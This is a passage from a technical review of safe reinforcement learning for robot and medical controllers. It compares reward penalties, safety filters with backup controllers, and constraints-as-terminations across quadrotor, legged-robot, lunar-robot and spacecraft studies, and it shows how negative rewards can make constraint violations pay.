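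A neural network has controlled insulin delivery in people too. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, describes a small randomised trial in which each participant used both a neural-network controller and an established model-based one. Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with the established controller, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% with the network and 1.8% with the established controller. The network needed a sixth of the computation, and the review suggests that such networks will be used in the near term to make proven control methods more efficient. The trial therefore supports using neural networks in pumps, but it provides little evidence about whether a penalty in training can prevent rare, dangerous lows.

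## Quadrotors and legged robots: penalties combined with safety filters and early termination

During training, engineers can combine a penalty with a safety filter, which replaces dangerous commands before the robot carries them out, or with early termination, which cuts off future reward after a violation. In simulated quadrotor tests, filters prevented nearly all violations, but controllers trained with a filter broke limits once it was removed. Early termination greatly reduced the time that legged robots spent over most of their limits. When it is combined with ordinary penalties, however, a violation can increase the controller's total reward.

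### How a filter works during training

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used PPO to train a small quadrotor to fly a figure of eight. Fifty times a second, the network proposes thrusts for the four rotors, and the filter checks the proposal:

1. Using a model of the drone, it searches for a sequence of 20 commands, covering the next 0.4 seconds, that stays as close as possible to what the network wants.
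2. The sequence must keep the drone within its limits on position, speed, tilt and rotation, even if the model is wrong by up to a set amount. It must end in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe.
3. The drone carries out the first command of this sequence. If the network's proposal was safe, this is the proposal itself.

The projection in the heating study covered only the next step. A fast drone needs a check that covers more steps because it can be within its limits but already unable to stop in time.

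As with the heating projection, all proposals that the filter turns into the same command earn the same reward, so the network has little reason to propose safe commands. A correction penalty separates these proposals by subtracting

α × (proposed command − corrected command)²

If α = 1 and the filter reduces proposals of 6 and 8 to 5, the network loses 1 point for proposing 6 and 9 points for proposing 8. It therefore loses points before the drone breaks any limit, and loses more for worse proposals. A violation penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount, β, at each step where the drone breaks a limit. It doesn't need a filter, but it applies only after the mistake.

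### The effect of the two penalty weights

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested four values of α with the filter on during training. The filter also rejected starting positions from which it couldn't find a safe sequence. For comparison, they trained controllers without a filter at four values of β. They used five seeds for each setting. The limits on position are 5% tighter than the figure of eight, so a drone that follows the path perfectly breaks them. The highest possible return is 250, and the returns in the table exclude both penalties. The chattering score measures how fast the commands change, so a lower score means smoother commands.

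| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Chattering, filter on | Training steps over a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
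| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

None of the controllers broke a limit in the final test with the filter on. The few violations during training occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed a limit slightly when it found no fully safe sequence.

Chattering happens when the network repeatedly outputs actions that would exceed a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects them. Both penalties reduced chattering because they discourage such actions. Both also lowered the return at their highest weights, and with β above 1 the controllers didn't learn the task.

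Training with the filter improved the final return only slightly. The best setting, α = 1, scored 7% higher than no penalty and 2% higher than β = 0.1, and the 2% difference is well within the spread of the results. The α = 1 setting also chattered more than β = 0.1. An engineer could therefore train with a well-chosen violation penalty, add the filter afterwards, and lose very little performance.

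The filter's main advantages are safer training and fewer training steps. With α = 10, the filtered controller reached 80% of its final return in a seventh of the steps that the fastest unfiltered controller needed, and a return of 200 in 1.8 times fewer steps. Each step took about five times as long to compute, though, so in wall-clock time the filtered controller reached the 80% mark about 1.4 times faster but took nearly three times as long to reach a return of 200. Fewer steps matter most when training on a real drone, because each step then takes flight time and risks a crash.

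The researchers also flew five trials per controller on a real quadrotor. The controller trained with α = 1 had the best return, 316.1 out of 375, compared with 311.7 for β = 1 and 263.5 for no penalty. The violation penalty gave the smoothest flight, with a chattering score of 143.8 against 199.9 for α = 1. However, its controller broke limits in 14.3% of training steps, compared with 6.3% for α = 1 and 2.7% for α = 10.

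### Why the filter has to stay on

Every controller broke limits when the researchers removed the filter, although larger values of α or β led to fewer violations. With α = 0.1 and 1, the return also fell from more than 200 to 11 and 31, respectively, because these networks had learned to fly only with the filter correcting their commands.

Engineers therefore can't remove the filter after training to save computing power. They have to test and maintain the network and the filter as one system. They also need to plan for the filter failing in flight, because the network may be far less capable without it than an ordinary network. A larger α gives some protection. With α = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, though it varied much more without it. This seems a better choice than α = 1, which raised the return with the filter on by only about 3 points.

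The type of training example also matters. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of training controllers to balance a pendulum. In the first, the program replaced each dangerous command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. In the second, it kept the dangerous command as a training example with a large penalty, then brought the pendulum safely to the end of the run. In tests from the same 1,000 starting positions, controllers trained the first way issued a dangerous command in every run, while those trained the second way never did. By the rule of three, the second method's failure rate is below about 0.3% per run. This suggests that a network should train on its own dangerous commands, not only on the safe replacements. But a pendulum is much easier to control than a quadrotor, so the result doesn't show that a penalty can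 make a filter unnecessary in general.

### A filter with a learned backup controller

A filter restricts the network more than necessary if its backup controller is weak. For example, a quadrotor can safely fly closer to a ceiling if its backup controller can recover quickly from a fast climb. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) therefore use reinforcement learning to train the backup first.

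The backup's task is to bring the drone from as many states as possible into a small region around hovering, without breaking a limit on the way. Inside that region, a simple linear controller provably keeps the drone safe. At each step of the main task, the program simulates the backup for two seconds from the current state and works out which commands would still let the backup reach the region safely. It then replaces the network's command with the nearest permitted one. The learned backup needs no separate safety proof, because the program checks at every step that it would work.

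The replacement is also part of the network's training. The training algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposed command would change the permitted one, and adjust the network accordingly.

In the main test, a simulated quadrotor has to follow a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 m, above the height limit of 3 m. The penalty baselines use SAC and subtract 1 or 1,000 from the reward for each step above the limit. Each method had ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed. The position errors are averages over the middle half of the seeds.

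| Method | Position error | Episodes without a violation | Same, worst seed | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.00 m | 47.3% | 0% | 0.62 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 1.14 m | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.004 m |
| Lagrangian, limit of zero | 1.94 m | 58.6% | 0% | 1.79 m |
| CPO, limit of zero | 10.62 m | 70.0% | 0% | 2.41 m |
| Filter, hand-designed backup | 1.34 m | 100% | 100% | 0 |
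| Filter, learned backup | 0.59 m | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The penalty of 1,000 nearly eliminated violations, and the worst of the 10,000 episodes exceeded the ceiling by only 4 mm. But the controller's position error was almost twice that of the filter with the learned backup. The penalty of 1 failed to keep the controller safe, and its worst seed exceeded the ceiling in every episode. It also didn't clearly improve tracking over the larger penalty, since their uncertainty ranges overlap.

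The results were similar for a simulated vehicle that had to follow a winding path inside a lane. The path swings 2.5 m to each side, but the vehicle may move only 1.8 m from the centre, so even a perfect controller would have a sideways error of about 0.35 m. The filter with the learned backup had an error of 0.53 m and no violations. With a penalty of 1, the typical error was the same, but the vehicle stayed in its lane in only 1.8% of episodes. With a penalty of 1,000, there were also no violations in 10,000 episodes, but the error was 1.11 m, about twice the filter's.

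On the quadrotor task, Yun and colleagues started the penalty methods fairly, from the same initial network as their own method. But they tried only two penalty weights, one a thousand times the other. A weight of 10 or 100 might have given few violations and better tracking.

The learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant quadrotor states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, and from 69.3% of states just below the ceiling, compared with 35.5%. The filter therefore interfered less with the loop, and the position error fell by 56%.

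Yun and colleagues also removed the filter from their best quadrotor controller after training. The controller then exceeded the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes, by an average of 0.49 m. Adding the filter to a network trained without it gave perfect safety but much worse tracking. Compared with that combination, training with the filter reduced tracking errors by 41% to 45%. This is a larger benefit than Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found, perhaps because a loop requires more of the drone near its limits.

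### Constraints as terminations

Early termination is a simpler safeguard that needs no model of the robot at run time. In its plainest form, it ends the episode at the first violation, as it does for some of the driving controllers. This often prevents learning. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that it stopped unfiltered quadrotor controllers from converging. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) found that a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits earned no reward when trained this way, probably because an untrained robot breaks at least one limit almost immediately.

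Their method, constraints as terminations (CaT), gives each violation a probability of ending the episode. For each limit, this probability is

δ = cap × (excess over the limit) / (largest recent excess)

The largest recent excess is a moving average of the maximum excess in each batch of training data. The fraction can't exceed 1. If the robot breaks several limits at once, only the largest δ counts.

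The simulated robot keeps moving, but the program multiplies the reward at that step, and all later rewards, by 1 − δ. Suppose a robot walks at 0.35 m/s with a speed limit of 0.25 m/s, the largest recent excess is 0.4 m/s and the cap is 25%. Then δ = 0.25 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.0625, so the robot keeps about 94% of its reward from that step on. After 20 such steps, it keeps only about 28%. Slowing to within the limit at any point stops the losses from growing, so the robot can still learn to recover.

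Hard limits have a cap of 100%, and a large enough violation of one removes all future reward. Soft limits have a lower cap, which rises during training so that the robot can explore first. CATS uses a growing penalty weight for the same purpose.

On flat ground in simulation, the robot exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time with CaT and 8% of the time with a method that adds penalties to the training loss. CaT also gave 15% more reward, and its results varied much less across the four seeds. The researchers then ran their controllers on a real Solo-12 robot, which climbed stairs, a steep slope and a high platform.

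### How a penalty can make a violation pay

The formula works as intended only if the reward is positive. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* that it shrinks penalties as well as task rewards.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for its task in one step and loses 3 for an abrupt command, for a total of −2. If it also breaks a limit and the program multiplies its reward by 0.2, the total becomes −0.4, so the violation raises its score by 1.6 points.

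| Reward at one step | Without a violation | With a violation (× 0.2) | Effect of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, penalty 3 | −2 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Task 5, penalty 3 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Task 1, smoothness reward 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.21 | −0.84 |

The effect on later rewards can be even larger. If the robot expects −2 at this step and each of the next nine, a single violation now raises the total from −20 to −4. Similarly, in insulin dosing, a reward that was never positive meant the controller could score higher if the patient died early.

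In the second row, the reward is positive, so the violation still lowers the score, but only by 1.6 points, compared with 4 if the reward had no penalty. The penalty therefore weakens the limit's effect even when it doesn't reverse it. This is especially likely with penalties for high power or abrupt commands, because the movements that incur them also tend to break limits on torque and speed.

A factor of 0.2 requires a cap of at least 80%. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use a 25% cap for soft limits, so the factor is never below 0.75 and −2 becomes −1.5 at worst. The incentive still favours the wrong behaviour, but less strongly. With a hard limit, −2 can become 0.

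Their remedy is to make every term in the reward positive or zero. A penalty on some quantity x, such as power or the change in a command, becomes a reward for keeping x small:

exp(−x/μ)

This is 1 when x is 0, about 0.37 when x equals μ, and close to 0 when x is large. In the table's third row, x/μ is 3, which gives a smoothness reward of 0.05. A violation can now only reduce the score. The scale μ has to suit the robot, because the curve is nearly flat when x is much larger than μ. For leg power, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues set μ to 450 W, half the motors' nominal peak.

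The original work partly addressed this problem, although they say it didn't. Chane-Sane and colleagues state that they assume positive rewards and that any reward with a lower bound can meet this assumption. A designer can add a constant to the reward at every step. In the first example, adding 3 points gives 1 without a violation and 0.2 with one. However, the constant also determines how much reward a violation can remove, so the designer again has a weight to choose.

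Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues demonstrate the flaw algebraically. They didn't train a second robot with ordinary penalties, so we can't tell from this study how often the flaw spoils a real training run.

### Results on the simulated lunar robot

The robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a six-joint arm, is simulated in a sixth of Earth's gravity. It has ten seconds to walk to a target up to about 2.5 m away and bring its gripper to a given position and angle. On easy terrain, the average error was 3.22 cm and 6.83° over 5,000 episodes, even though the test ground was softer than any in training. The position error rose to about 7 cm on the steepest hills and 13 cm on crater slopes of 30°.

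The hard limits forbid falls, hard footfalls and contact by any part of the robot other than its feet. The robot broke none of these limits in 5,000 episodes on easy terrain, so by the rule of three the violation rate there is below about 0.06% of episodes.

To see what the soft limits contributed, the researchers trained three further controllers with some or all of them removed. The figures are the percentage of time over each limit:

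| Soft limit | All limits active | No soft limits | No speed limit | No posture limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 11.58 | 22.66 | 21.79 | 12.78 |
| Posture (leg joints near normal position) | 6.45 | 38.60 | 7.94 | 52.91 |
| Foot slipping | 2.52 | 4.27 | 2.53 | 2.75 |
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 13.92 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 4.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Stumbling | 0 | 3.42 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one limit increased violations of that limit but had little effect on most of the others, so the limits are easier to adjust separately. Adding the soft limits almost eliminated excessive knee torque but only halved the time over the speed limit.

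Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues attribute the speeding to the task. At 0.25 m/s, the robot covers exactly 2.5 m in ten seconds, so only the arm's reach gives it a little time to spare for the farthest targets. The reward also encourages speeding, because the robot earns points for every step it spends at a target, even a nearby one. With a cap of 25%, a small excess over the limit can be worth the loss.

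Unexpectedly, removing only the posture limit led to more violations of it than removing all the soft limits. The paper describes only one controller for each version, so the difference may be due to variation between training runs. The researchers say the robot tracked its targets about as well without the soft limits, but they don't give its errors, so the effect of the limits on task performance is uncertain. They also don't report how far the robot exceeded each limit.

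### Limits that fade in precise work

Dividing by the largest recent excess causes another problem when a task has several phases. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a piece of tumbling debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. The spacecraft can exceed the same limit by a very large amount in one phase and only slightly in the phase that needs the most precision, so the division can make the penalty for the smaller violations very small.

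Suppose the largest recent excess is 10 units and the precise phase has a typical excess of 0.1. With a cap of 25%, δ is only 0.25%, so the limit hardly affects the controller in the phase where it matters most. *SoloParkour* (2024), a system for legged robots that use vision, takes the square root of each violation to reduce the influence of extreme values. In this example, that would raise δ to 2.5%. The spacecraft's designers instead split the limit into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only around contact, each with its own scale. The controller succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials, while a version with a single limit failed as they had predicted.

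### Costs and guarantees

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Yun and colleagues' proof assumes that the equations of motion are known exactly, and they tested only in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured model errors of up to 0.1267 on their real drone but designed the filter for errors of up to 0.0515, because they considered the highest values outliers. This made the filter usable, but its formal guarantee no longer covered every error they had measured.

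Small robots may also lack the computing power to run a safety filter. Yun and colleagues' filter took 0.62 milliseconds per decision, well within the 20 milliseconds available, but it ran on a data-centre graphics processor that a small drone couldn't carry. Training took about 13 hours.

Filters are harder to build when the robot has to find obstacles with a camera, because the filter has no complete map. In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) use a planner with a weaker guarantee. It starts from a learned controller's suggestions, samples possible flight paths and limits the estimated probability of a collision over a short period, with a stated level of confidence. They flew it on a real fixed-wing aircraft with a depth camera. They also warn that planners of this kind need more computation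 as the model gets more complex, and that filters designed for the worst case can be overly cautious.

CaT adds almost no computation and works with ordinary PPO, but the designer has to check the sign of every reward term. It also doesn't guarantee safety. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues suggest adding a certified filter to their lunar robot.

Plain penalties remain common because they are easy to add. *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a humanoid controller whose reward subtracts points for abrupt commands, unwanted contacts and joints beyond their limits. The episode also ends if any tracked body part is more than 50 cm from its target. The reward includes positive terms for tracking and survival, which should discourage the controller from ending episodes early as long as they outweigh the penalties.

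A penalty may be enough if the remaining violations are small and the designer can leave a margin. The quadrotor that Yun and colleagues trained with a heavy penalty never exceeded its ceiling by more than 4 mm, so training it with a ceiling a few centimetres lower might have kept it below the real one. They didn't test this, and the margin would be based on test flights rather than a proof.
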